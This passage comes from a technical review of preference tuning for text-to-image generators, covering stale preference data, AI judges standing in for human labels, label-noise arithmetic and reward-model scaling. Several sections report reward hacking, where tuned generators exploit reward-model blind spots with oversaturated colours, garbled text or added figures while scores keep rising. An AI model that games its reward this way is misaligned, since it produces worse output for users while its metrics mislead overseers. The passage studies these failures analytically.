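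Two of these problems, the fewer steps and the proportionally smaller correction, would tend to reduce the larger model's gain. So a smaller gain at 8 billion parameters would have been weak evidence for diminishing returns, while an equal or larger gain, measured on enough prompts, would have been fairly good evidence against them.

### When both images are worse than the generator's own

Even if both runs were the same length, votes on old images would distort the comparison. Suppose two old images score 0 and 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. People would choose the better one 73% of the time, so the vote is reasonably reliable. Suppose also that a newer generator's images for the same prompt score between 3 and 4. The vote reflects what separates a 0 from a 1, perhaps a face with both eyes in place, but the newer generator can only improve by learning what separates a 3 from a 4. A weaker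 generator, whose images score about the same as the old ones, would learn more from the same vote. Gains would therefore seem to shrink with model size, although fresh votes might help both generators equally.

Chen and colleagues similarly blame flawed image pairs, and add that training on them often improves one quality, such as smoothness, but worsens texture. One of their measurements supports the idea that flawed pairs matter more for newer generators. After training on Pick-a-Pic, Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 3.70 to 3.78 on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 4.00 to 3.88. Their photograph-based method raised the newer generator to 4.20. DeQA is only a single model's estimate, but it is useful here because it measures visible quality, whereas most of the other scores are meant to predict votes.

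Hong and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, which they call reference mismatch. The Diffusion-DPO loss falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was under the base model, even if the loser is still more likely overall. Suppose the base model gives the winner a log-probability 10 lower than the loser's because the winner is in an unfamiliar style. If training narrows the gap to 8, the loss falls, but the loser is still about 3,000 times as probable as the winner.

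A strong generator is closer to the opposite case, in which the base model already assigns much higher likelihood to winners than to losers. Hong and colleagues argue that further tuning may then bring only marginal benefit. They point to language models, where preference tuning after careful training on high-quality examples had added little or nothing. This part of the argument isn't conclusive. The Diffusion-DPO loss starts at ln 2 however much more likely the winners are under the base model, so training still pushes the generator in the same direction. Experiments would have to show whether that push improves its images.

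The experimental results are mixed. In a revised version of *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the mismatch between SDXL and the images used to tune it was smaller for general preference tuning than for four more specialised tasks, such as learning a cartoon style or a particular person's dog. One likely reason is that some of the images in Pick-a-Pic, the general preference dataset, came from versions of SDXL. Generators released after the dataset was collected don't have that advantage.

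In the same paper, training SDXL to imitate only the winning images lowered its PickScore from 22.4 to 22.0, while Diffusion-DPO, which uses both winners and losers, raised it to 22.9. The winners were apparently poor examples to imitate, but the difference between winners and losers was still useful for training. *InPO* (2025) also judges the Pick-a-Pic images inferior to SDXL's own, yet reports consistent improvements from Diffusion-DPO. So labels on worse images can still help a stronger generator, though they may help less than labels on its own images.

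Jiang and colleagues tested image quality more directly by tuning SDXL on HPDv3, a newer collection with 1.17 million labelled pairs, and on a high-quality subset of it. Diffusion-DPO raised the ImageReward score from 0.66 to 0.82 with the subset and to 0.92 with the full collection, which suggests that SDXL also learned from the poorer images. However, the full collection also contains more pairs, so the result doesn't show how much a poor pair helps compared with a good one.

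### The gap between the training pairs and new images

Old pairs may also worsen another weakness of DPO. Jiang and colleagues describe a generalization gap, in which a generator fits the labelled pairs without improving as much on new prompts. They illustrate it with a toy generator that produces points on a plane in eight clusters, four of them marked as preferred. Diffusion-DPO moved the generator away from the ideal result, and long training made it stop producing some of the clusters it should have kept.

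The ratio between the tuned and base models' probabilities for an image should act as a reward, so it should be higher for the winner of a pair than for the loser. An earlier version of *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang et al., 2025) reports that, for a generator tuned with Diffusion-DPO, this was true of only 48% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. With the paper's own variant, it was true of more than 60%. Evidently a generator can produce better-scoring images without having learned to tell winners from losers, so a small gain from a set of labels may reflect the training method more than the labels or the generator.

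Jiang and colleagues' remedy gives some idea of how much the standard method leaves unused. They train a generator briefly with DPO, then exaggerate the difference between its predictions and the base model's when generating images. For SDXL, this gave an average win rate of 70.3% over the base model, compared with 65.2% for the released Diffusion-DPO version. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it made almost no difference (63.7% against 63.8%). By this method, the larger generator gained more from Pick-a-Pic than the smaller one, the reverse of what Kang and colleagues' figures suggest. All of these figures are averages over automatic judges, and people might not agree with them.

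### Fresh pairs

Labelling images from the generator being tuned avoids the problem of out-of-date pairs. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that DPO worked better with pairs generated during training than with the fixed Pick-a-Pic pairs, and attributes the difference to a closer match with the current generator. The comparison probably changed the labeller as well as the images, since people can't easily label images during an automated run.

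A single batch of on-policy pairs doesn't stay on-policy, either, because the generator changes throughout training while the labels stay fixed, so the mismatch grows (*SAIL*, 2026). Labels would go out of date sooner for a generator that learns quickly. If larger generators learn faster, as larger language models do on mathematics problems, they would need new votes more often. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) avoids collecting new votes by using a fixed set of good images as winners and the current generator's own images as losers. This keeps half of each pair up to date, but it assumes that the fixed images are better than the generator's, which becomes less likely as generators improve.

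Fresh votes also complicate a comparison between sizes. If each generator learns from votes on its own images, the two train on different labels, which may not be equally informative. Suppose a small generator's two images for a prompt typically differ by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a more consistent large generator's differ by 0.3. People would pick the better image 73% of the time for the small generator and 57% for the large one. Ten thousand votes on the large generator's images would then be much noisier than ten thousand on the small one's, so the large generator could gain less even if it learned just as well from equally reliable votes.

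## AI labels in place of human labels

Collecting new human votes for every new generator is slow, so developers often have an AI model label the images instead. Some prompt a general vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to judge them. Its labels depend on the prompt and on its training, and they can be wrong because it may never have learned what people like. Others use a reward model trained on earlier human votes, which in effect extends those votes to new images. Its labels can be wrong because it may carry over judgments that people made about much worse images.

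### GPT-4V as a judge

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, built VisionPrefer, a collection of 1.2 million preference choices by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. They took prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4 rewrite them to remove stock phrases, such as the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, which appeared in about 15% of the originals. For each of 179,000 prompts, they made four images, using generators that ranged from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL. GPT-4V rated every image for prompt-following, fidelity (whether things have their proper shape), aesthetics and harmlessness. They averaged the four ratings to decide which image won.

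They then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a form of DPO, once on VisionPrefer and once on each of three collections of human labels. People compared the results with the untuned generator's images on three sets of test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the tuned generator:

| Training labels | DiffusionDB prompts | ImageReward prompts | HPD v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
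| ImageReward collection (human) | 54.31 | 53.87 | 55.01 |
| HPD (human) | 57.08 | 55.71 | 54.49 |
| Pick-a-Pic (human) | 59.43 | 58.33 | 58.23 |
| VisionPrefer (GPT-4V) | 59.03 | 59.17 | 59.44 |

On the DiffusionDB prompts, the AI labels (VisionPrefer) had 275 wins and the Pick-a-Pic votes had 277, each out of about 466 comparisons, for preference gains of 0.37 and 0.38. Over all three sets of prompts, VisionPrefer had 736 wins and Pick-a-Pic had 730, each out of roughly 1,240. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two would be about 4 percentage points either way, or 0.16 in preference gain. That is nearly half the gain, so one set of labels could still be noticeably better than the other.

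In this study, each tuned generator made 64 images per prompt, and people ranked only the three that a reward model rated best. The win rates therefore combine the effects of tuning and selection. The number of people who took part is also unclear. The published paper mentions ten annotators, while an earlier version with the same win counts, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024), mentions three.

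VisionPrefer has about 40% more labels than Pick-a-Pic and three times as many prompts, with different images. Even an exact tie between the two datasets wouldn't show that one GPT-4V label is as useful as one human label. The greater number and variety of labels in VisionPrefer could have compensated for lower quality per label.

Wu and colleagues also tuned only one small generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their study doesn't show whether generator size matters. AI labels could match human labels for this generator, whose faults are often obvious, but do worse for one whose images differ in subtler ways. *MJ-Bench* (2024) compared feedback from six AI judges and had people evaluate the resulting images, but it too tuned only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

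Two other findings from VisionPrefer do bear on stronger generators. GPT-4V gave most images the top rating for fidelity and for harmlessness. As generators improve, more pairs will presumably tie on these ratings, so the label will depend on the other two ratings. The written instructions given to GPT-4V also had a clear effect. When Wu and colleagues tuned the generator with a reward model trained on VisionPrefer, an automatic detector flagged 4.4% of the images it made from unsafe prompts, compared with 22.3% when they used PickScore. Without the harmlessness ratings, the figure rose to 20.2%. A prompted judge can thus apply a standard that ordinary human votes don't reflect.

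### Reward models as judges

The 2023 paper that introduced Diffusion-DPO also tried AI labels, using existing scoring models such as PickScore to choose the winner of each pair. In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) describe this as a preliminary exploration and go further with Syn-Pic, a dataset that keeps the Pick-a-Pic prompts but replaces the images with ones from four more recent generators, including SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Five existing models scored the images, and each image's overall score was the share of comparisons it won. Four of the five had been trained on human votes. The fifth, VQAScore, uses a general model to judge whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

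Karthik and colleagues' training method, RankDPO, uses the full ranking of the images for a prompt and gives each pair a weight in the DPO loss:

weight = |2^s₁ − 2^s₂| × |1/ln(1 + r₁) − 1/ln(1 + r₂)|

Here s is an image's share of wins and r is its rank. If four images have shares of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the pair with the best and worst images counts about 18 times as much as the middle pair. This weighting should also reduce the effect of label noise, since judges are most likely to get close pairs wrong.

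To see how much the labels matter, Karthik and colleagues also tuned SDXL with ordinary DPO on labels from several sources. DSG measures how well images follow long prompts, and Q-Align estimates their visual quality:

| Labels | DSG | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned SDXL) | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| Random | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Human votes on the old Pick-a-Pic images | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| One reward model, HPSv2.1 | 78.04 | 0.83 |
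| All five scoring models | 78.84 | 0.81 |

The labels from five models raised the DSG score twice as much as the human votes did. But the human votes were about older images, and Karthik and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, so the table can't show that the AI labels were better. Random labels push the generator equally often in both directions, so on average they should teach it nothing, but training on them still raised the score by a point. That gives some idea of how much of the human votes' two-point rise could have come from something other than preferences.

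Karthik and colleagues also applied RankDPO to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which gained less than SDXL. On the DSG test, SDXL rose from 74.65 to 79.26 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 85.54 to 86.78, gains of 0.26 and 0.10 on the log-odds scale. On GenEval, the log-odds gains were closer, at 0.25 and 0.20. These results don't show that larger models gain less, because Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although stronger, is slightly smaller. It has 2 billion parameters, and SDXL's image network has about 2.6 billion. Before RankDPO, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had already gone through DPO on 3 million human preferences, so its smaller gain may reflect diminishing returns in labels. People compared only the SDXL versions, on 450 prompts, and preferred the RankDPO version to both the untuned and Diffusion-DPO versions.

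### A generator that labels its own images

The generator being tuned can also label image pairs itself. In *SAIL*, the generator first trains on 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. It then makes eight images for each new prompt and scores each one by how much lower its own error in predicting the noise is than the original model's. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images become a new labelled pair. Training continues on a mixture of these pairs and the human-labelled ones.

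Because *SAIL* reports results after each stage for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, it allows a rough comparison of label sources across two generators. The table shows how much each stage raised three reward models' scores:

| Reward model | 50,000 human pairs, SD 1.5 | 50,000 human pairs, SDXL | Two rounds of own labels, SD 1.5 | Two rounds of own labels, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
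| ImageReward | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| HPSv2 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The larger generator gained more from the human pairs on all three measures, while the two generators gained about the same from their own labels. *SAIL* also reports that ordinary Diffusion-DPO on all 851,000 human pairs raised PickScore by almost the same amount for both, 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.46 for SDXL. With only 50,000 pairs, SDXL achieved 59% of that gain and Stable Diffusion 1.5 achieved 40%. This suggests that the larger generator needed fewer labels, so an experiment should test more than one quantity of labels. However, the evidence is thin, especially because Pick-a-Pic includes images from SDXL itself.

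It is also surprising that a generator's own labels help at all, because Kang and colleagues found that a generator tuned with Diffusion-DPO ranked only 48% of labelled pairs correctly. *SAIL* averages each score over ten random draws of noise and uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight images, which may make the ranking more reliable. But the generator's only information about human taste comes from the first 50,000 pairs, so an error learned from them can carry into every later round.

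### What a noisy label costs

Wu and colleagues defend using GPT-4V as a judge because it matched human labels about 70% of the time, roughly as often as people agree with each other. They quote human agreement rates of 65.3% for the ImageReward collection and 78.1% for HPD. The gap between those rates greatly affects how many labels a developer needs.

Suppose one image in each pair really is better, and every annotator picks it with probability p. Suppose also that annotators make mistakes independently, and equally often in favour of either image. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

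a = p² + (1 − p)²

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)²

A wrong label pushes the generator in the opposite direction from a right one, so the average push in the right direction is only 2p − 1 times as strong as it would be with perfect labels. The random variation between pushes hardly changes, because most of it comes from differences between the pairs. Averaging over n labels divides this variation by √n, so to learn the preference as reliably as before, the developer needs to increase n in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)², which equals 1/(2a − 1).

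At 78.1% agreement, the developer needs 1/0.562, or 1.8, times as many labels as with perfect annotators. At 65.3%, the developer needs 1/0.306, or 3.3, times as many. The lower agreement rate thus multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1.8, although the annotators' accuracy, p, falls only from 87% to 78%.

The same reasoning gives an estimate for GPT-4V. If its accuracy is q and it agrees with a person at rate b, then 2b − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With b at 70%, q is 86% on the ImageReward collection and 77% on HPD. One GPT-4V label would be worth about 1.7 human labels on the first collection and half a human label on the second. So the same 70% agreement can mean that GPT-4V is more accurate than a single person or clearly less accurate. These figures are rough, since Wu and colleagues give GPT-4V's accuracy only approximately. The formula also holds only if GPT-4V and people make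 mistakes independently. If both tend to overlook a sixth finger, they will agree more often than the formula predicts from their accuracy.

The calculation means something different if people disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer a painted look for some prompt, 30% prefer a photographic one, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people would agree 58% of the time, and the formula would count every minority vote as an error. It would still give the right number of votes needed to find out what the majority prefers. But a generator that switched from photographs to paintings would win only 70% of comparisons, a preference gain of 0.85, however many votes were collected and however reliable the labels were.

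In this example, an AI judge that always chose the painting would look like a perfect annotator. Its labels would tune the generator faster than human votes would, but they would not show that almost a third of people wanted something else. To serve both groups, a developer would have to know who cast each vote. This matters more as generators stop making errors such as malformed hands, because a larger share of the remaining disagreement is then probably about taste. The gain from preference labels could then shrink in large generators, whether people or an AI supplied the labels.

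### How often current judges agree with people

Several papers from 2026 test vision-language models on MMRB2, a benchmark with 1,000 text-to-image pairs labelled by experts. According to *MJ1* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts on 63.1% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 70.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on 74.4%. *RubricRM* (2026) also reports 74.4%, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download. On the pairs from WISE, which tests whether generators can apply knowledge of the world, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

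These rates are close to GPT-4V's 70% on older images, but the newer pairs may be harder, so judges may still have improved. Accuracy depends a lot on how hard the pairs are. On *RubricRM*'s three text-to-image benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 84.8%. For one of them, *RubricRM* had three experts relabel the pairs and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. Experts also make mistakes, so even a perfect judge wouldn't always agree with a single expert.

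How a developer asks for a label also affects its quality. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4V was more accurate when it rated each image than when it ranked two. *AutoRubric-T2I* found the opposite for Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy fell from 70.8% to 36.6% when it scored images one at a time instead of comparing two, probably because it often gave both the same score. In *VIEScore2* (2026), OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6-terra gave 285 tied scores and 59 unreadable answers on the 1,000 MMRB2 pairs. Its accuracy was 61.4% when each of these counted as half right, which implies about 67% on the 656 pairs where it chose a winner.

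If the formula for noise holds, a developer needs about 6.7 times as many labels from a judge that agrees with people 59.4% of the time as from one that agrees 74.4% of the time. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(2b − 1)², where b is the judge's rate of agreement, provided both judges are compared with the same people. The developer can afford the extra labels if AI labels are cheap enough, but the calculation treats all of the judge's mistakes as random.

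### Errors that more labels don't remove

Collecting more labels averages out an AI judge's random mistakes but not its consistent biases. These biases matter more as the images in a pair become harder to tell apart.

In the earlier example, a small generator's two images for a prompt differ by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a large generator's differ by 0.3. Human votes are right 73% of the time for the small generator and 57% for the large one, so the large one needs about ten times as many human labels, but with enough of them it still learns to make better images. Suppose an AI judge makes no random mistakes but adds 0.5 to the score of whichever image has the stronger colours, and that colour has nothing to do with quality. This bonus is too small to change the winner for the small generator, but for the large one it makes the more colourful image win every time, including in the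 half of all pairs where that image is worse. Training the large generator on more AI labels would therefore make its colours stronger without making its images better.

In this example, AI labels are better than human labels for the small generator and useless for the large one. Researchers who tuned only the small generator would conclude that human labels were unnecessary. The result depends on the large generator's images varying in colour as much as the small one's. If they became more alike in colour as well as in quality, the bias would matter less.

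Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that existing reward models have a bias of this kind. Many started out as models that measure how well an image and a caption match, such as CLIP. Ba and colleagues approximate CLIP's score as

score ≈ S/√(T × (S + E))

where T is the information in the prompt, S is the information that the image shares with it, and E is everything else in the image, such as texture and background detail. Suppose T is 10. A plain image with S = 8 and E = 8 scores 0.63. A richer image that also matches the prompt better, with S = 9 and E = 21, scores 0.52. According to Ba and colleagues, fine-tuning on human votes doesn't fully remove this penalty. They say that such reward models may therefore improve Stable Diffusion 1.5 but make Stable Diffusion 3.5 worse, by steering it towards sparse images.

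If so, the judge would cause returns to diminish as generators improve. But the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo don't clearly support this. Tuning with PickScore lowered its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.66, while HPS v2 left it unchanged and ImageReward raised it to 0.70. Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts. A generator tuned with one of Ba and colleagues' own reward models beat the untuned one 70.9% of the time and the PickScore-tuned one 61.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that the PickScore version would beat the untuned generator about 60% of the time. The same calculation with another of their reward models gives about 45%. The study doesn't report a direct comparison, so it's unclear whether people would prefer the PickScore version to the original.

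There is better evidence that different AI judges miss the same errors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares images from a generator tuned by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 images from its base model, as picked by a vision-language model. Among the images that people found incorrect, three vision-language judges all passed far more of the best-of-16 images than of the tuned generator's images. The measured gap between the two methods was therefore smaller with these judges than with people. One judge came from another group and used a language model from a different family, so the problem isn't limited to one product. The judges probably pass these incorrect images because the picker selects images that look right to a vision-language model, whether or not they are correct. If so, adding a second AI judge would do little to correct the first.

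Reward models trained on human votes also have blind spots. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained one on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare the outputs of AI models. The votes covered more than 100 generators and ran until June 2026, so out-of-date images were less of a problem than with Pick-a-Pic. Yet when they tuned FLUX.2-dev, a strong recent generator, against this reward model alone, the score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. They also found that some reward models encouraged unrequested, garbled text, and that tuned generators drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon.

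Ban and colleagues' solution combines the two kinds of AI label. Gemini models wrote about 180,000 yes-or-no questions for 10,000 training prompts, asking whether each requested thing was in the picture, and a general vision-language model answered them during training. The same model looked for known faults such as garbled text. If it found one, the image lost any positive reward from the preference score. Images without faults got no bonus, so the generator couldn't earn reward merely by satisfying the fault detector.

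With this combination, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202 on Arena's leaderboard, which is based on human votes, a preference gain of about 0.40. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, rose from 1204 to 1224, a gain of about 0.11. The uncertainty is about 19 points for the first rise and 14 for the second, but the better generator probably still gained less. However, the two differ in more than quality, and Ban and colleagues didn't test whether Ideogram-4 would have gained more from human votes on its own images.

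## Larger reward models for the same image generator

A generator may stop improving because its reward model can reward only the differences between images that it can detect. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tuned the same generators against reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. With the smallest reward models, the stronger of two generators gained less than the weaker one, but with the largest it gained more.

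### How RewardDance tunes a generator

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance, which makes the Seedream image generators, built their reward models from InternVL, a family of vision-language models. Each reward model receives a prompt, two images made from it, and instructions listing what to compare, such as whether the right objects are present. The instructions end with the question of whether one image is better than the other, and the reward is the probability that the model's next word is "yes".

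One of the two images is a reference. For each prompt, the untuned generator makes N images, the reward model compares them in pairs, and the overall winner becomes the reference. The tuned generator therefore earns a high reward only if its image beats the best of the N images it made before tuning.

The tuning method is ReFL (reward feedback learning), which appeared in 2023 with the reward model ImageReward. GRPO uses only an image's score, but ReFL also uses the score's gradient, which gives the change in score for a small change in any part of the image. If r is the reward, x the image and θ the generator's weights, the chain rule gives:

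∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

The first factor gives the changes to the image that would raise the reward, and the second gives the effect of each of the generator's weights on the image. The reward model's weights stay frozen. ReFL gets much more information from each image than a single score, but it also follows the reward model's mistakes directly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier researchers who suspected for this reason that gradient-based methods are more prone to reward hacking.

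### The gains of two generators

Wu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, a publicly available generator, and their own Seedream-3.0. Human evaluators then checked whether the images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The table gives the scores, out of 100, and the gains over the untuned generator:

| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev score | FLUX.1-dev gain | Seedream-3.0 score | Seedream-3.0 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
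| None | 67.0 | – | 74.1 | – |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 3.7 | 74.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 5.4 | 75.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 5.2 | 79.5 | 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 6.0 | 81.6 | 7.5 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 6.6 | 84.8 | 10.7 |

Seedream was the stronger generator before tuning. It gained about a fifth as much as FLUX with the smallest reward model (1 billion parameters), but 1.6 times as much with the largest. The pattern is the same in log-odds: Seedream gained 0.04 and FLUX 0.17 with the smallest reward model, while Seedream gained 0.67 and FLUX 0.32 with the largest. Researchers who used only the smallest reward model would have concluded that better generators gain less.

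When gains shrink as the image generator grows but the reward model stays the same, the reward model may be the limit. This could also partly explain why Hou and colleagues found smaller gains in larger language models, although they found this even with their larger reward model.

FLUX made most of its gain with the 2-billion-parameter reward model, so the reward model doesn't seem to have been its main limit. Increasing the reward model from 8 to 26 billion parameters raised its accuracy on pairs from public datasets from 71.9% to 80.9%, but raised FLUX's score by only 0.6 points. Seedream's score rose by 3.2 points with the same increase.

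Accuracy is an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. When the reward model's size increased from 2 to 4 billion parameters, its accuracy on held-out pairs from ByteDance's own data fell from 69.4% to 65.4%, but Seedream's score rose by 4.2 points. Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the public pairs a better guide, but that accuracy was the same at 4 and 8 billion parameters, while Seedream's score rose by another 2.1 points.

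Reward models can also be improved without adding parameters. Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model on written explanations of its judgments raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6, more than half the gain from moving to 26 billion parameters. Seedream also scored higher when Wu and colleagues used the best two of 16 images as references (83.6) than when they used the worst two (80.6).

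### Size, quality and measurement

FLUX and Seedream differ in much besides size, including their design and training data. FLUX.1-dev was a finished release, while the Seedream version was an intermediate one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The reward models may also have suited ByteDance's images better than FLUX's. The table therefore compares a stronger generator with a weaker one, and any effect of parameter count can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

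A second comparison, between Seedream-3.0 Lite and the full model, comes closer to isolating size. Lite has about a fifth of the full model's parameters. When the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, Lite's score rose from 65.5 to 67.3 and the full model's from 81.6 to 84.8. In log-odds, these gains are 0.08 and 0.23. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need larger reward models to reach their potential. However, these figures measure only the gain from enlarging the reward model, so Lite could still have gained more than the full model from tuning as a whole.

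The test also used only 240 prompts, so a score near 67 could have a standard error of up to 3 points. Lite's rise of 1.8 points and the 4.1-point gap between the gains of FLUX and Seedream with the largest reward model could therefore both be due to chance. Seedream's rise of 10.7 points is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

ByteDance built the reward models and Seedream, and uses its own prompt set and evaluation, so its scores don't come from an independent human test. The scores also measure how well images match their prompts, which the reward model is instructed to judge, rather than which images people prefer. On the public GenEval test, FLUX rose from 0.66 to 0.75 and Seedream from 0.69 to 0.79. Seedream, the stronger generator, again gained at least as much as FLUX, but the difference between their gains was much smaller than in ByteDance's evaluation.

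Wu and colleagues did ask people to compare videos directly, rating clips from the tuned version of Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, as better than, the same as or worse than clips from the untuned version. For videos made from text, the share rated better exceeded the share rated worse by 28 percentage points with the smallest reward model and 49 with the largest. If a tie counts as half a win, these are win rates of 64% and 74.5%, or preference gains of 0.58 and 1.07. The gain for the same generator was nearly twice as large with the largest reward model as with the smallest, though ByteDance ran this evaluation too.

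### Reward hacking and low variance

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, a small image generator, against several rewards and observed reward hacking. Tuning against HPS, which predicts human preference, led to oversaturated colours, and the quality measures started to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Using an object detector as the reward led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward, the generator made structural errors such as duplicated limbs.

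The reward models often failed to penalise such errors. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had a visible fault and the other didn't. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and ImageReward did so in 68%, if ties count as half.

Some generators learn to add people who aren't in the prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports this, along with a drift towards anime. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I*, the prompt was for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator tuned with the reward model HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

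Wu and colleagues argue that large reward models resist hacking. Their evidence is the variance of the reward over a moving window of 1,000 training steps. With reward models of 1 and 2 billion parameters, the variance almost disappeared late in training, while with 26 billion it stayed high. They interpret low variance as collapse, in which the generator keeps making one kind of image that scores well. High variance would then mean the generator is still producing different kinds of images.

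But reward variance can fall even if the images remain just as varied. Because the references come from the untuned generator, a tuned generator that has genuinely improved may beat them almost every time. Nearly every image would then earn a reward close to 1. Tuning would also slow down, because the gradient of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

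Easy prompts could have the same effect. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes SuperFlow, a method whose developers found that simple prompts produce little variation in reward and difficult ones a lot. As a generator improves, more prompts presumably become easy for it.

The variance also depends on how confident the reward model is. Suppose one reward model gives two images 0.4 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both rank the second image higher, but the variances are 0.01 and 0.16. A larger reward model might simply give more extreme probabilities.

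Reward variance can be low from the start if the judge can't tell the images apart. In *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) prompted a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model to output a score for each image as text. The model often gave every image for a prompt the same score, so the generator had nothing to learn from those images. After tuning, the generator won 28.0% of comparisons with its untuned version, lost 31.3% and tied the rest.

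A human score that fell while the reward kept rising would be better evidence of hacking. The human scores in *RewardDance* don't show this at the end of training. Even with the smallest reward model, Seedream finished slightly above its starting point, so the small reward models seem to have helped it little but not made it clearly worse. Wu and colleagues have good evidence that larger reward models produced better results, but weaker evidence that they did so by resisting hacking.

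### Later tests of better judges

*PromptEcho* supports the idea that a larger judge helps. The successful version of the method shows a vision-language model the generated image and measures the probability the model assigns to the original prompt as a description of it, rather than asking the model for a score. The reward is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens, the words or parts of words into which the model divides text. This gives each image a slightly different score and needs no preference labels.

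Liu and colleagues tuned Z-Image, an open image generator, with reward models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash then compared how well images from the tuned and untuned generators followed the prompts. With ties counted as half, the tuned generator won 59.2% of comparisons when tuned with the smaller reward model and 63.4% when tuned with the larger, for log-odds gains of 0.37 and 0.55. The larger reward model also gave better results on three of four public benchmark scores. However, the 32-billion-parameter model had also written the training prompts, which may have given it an advantage.

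With the larger judge, the gain was only 0.33 for Qwen-Image-2512, which won 58.2% of comparisons and has roughly three times as many parameters as Z-Image. The two generators started with almost the same GenEval score, so having less room to improve on that test doesn't seem to explain the larger one's smaller gain. But Liu and colleagues tried the smaller judge only on Z-Image, so it is unclear whether Qwen-Image-2512 gained less because of the judge or for some other reason.

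Ban and colleagues provide a stronger test, because they changed the judge for two generators. Their preference reward model has 27 billion parameters, about as many as ByteDance's largest. They tuned FLUX.2-dev and the stronger Ideogram-4 against it alone, then with added rewards for including what the prompt asked for and leaving out what the user wouldn't want. The table gives win rates against the untuned generators, as judged by two general models:

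| Reward | FLUX.2-dev, Gemini | Ideogram-4, Gemini | FLUX.2-dev, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram-4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 28.5% |
| With added rewards | 64.2% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 62.3% |

With preference alone, this large reward model didn't help either generator and made the stronger one much worse. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent reward hacking. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), reward models built from image generators became more accurate as they grew, but the generator tuned with one still showed reward hacking late in training.

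The added rewards helped Ideogram-4 about twice as much as FLUX.2-dev. When Gemini judged the images, the rewards raised the log-odds of winning by 1.23 for Ideogram-4 and 0.56 for FLUX.2-dev. The difference was similar when GPT-5.4 judged. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that the stronger Seedream generator benefited more from a better judge. The difference between Ideogram-4 and FLUX.2-dev isn't evidence about size, since Ideogram-4 has 9.3 billion parameters and FLUX.2-dev has 32 billion. Ban and colleagues also used different training settings for the two generators, including an extra reward for correct lettering in Ideogram-4, and ran each experiment only once.

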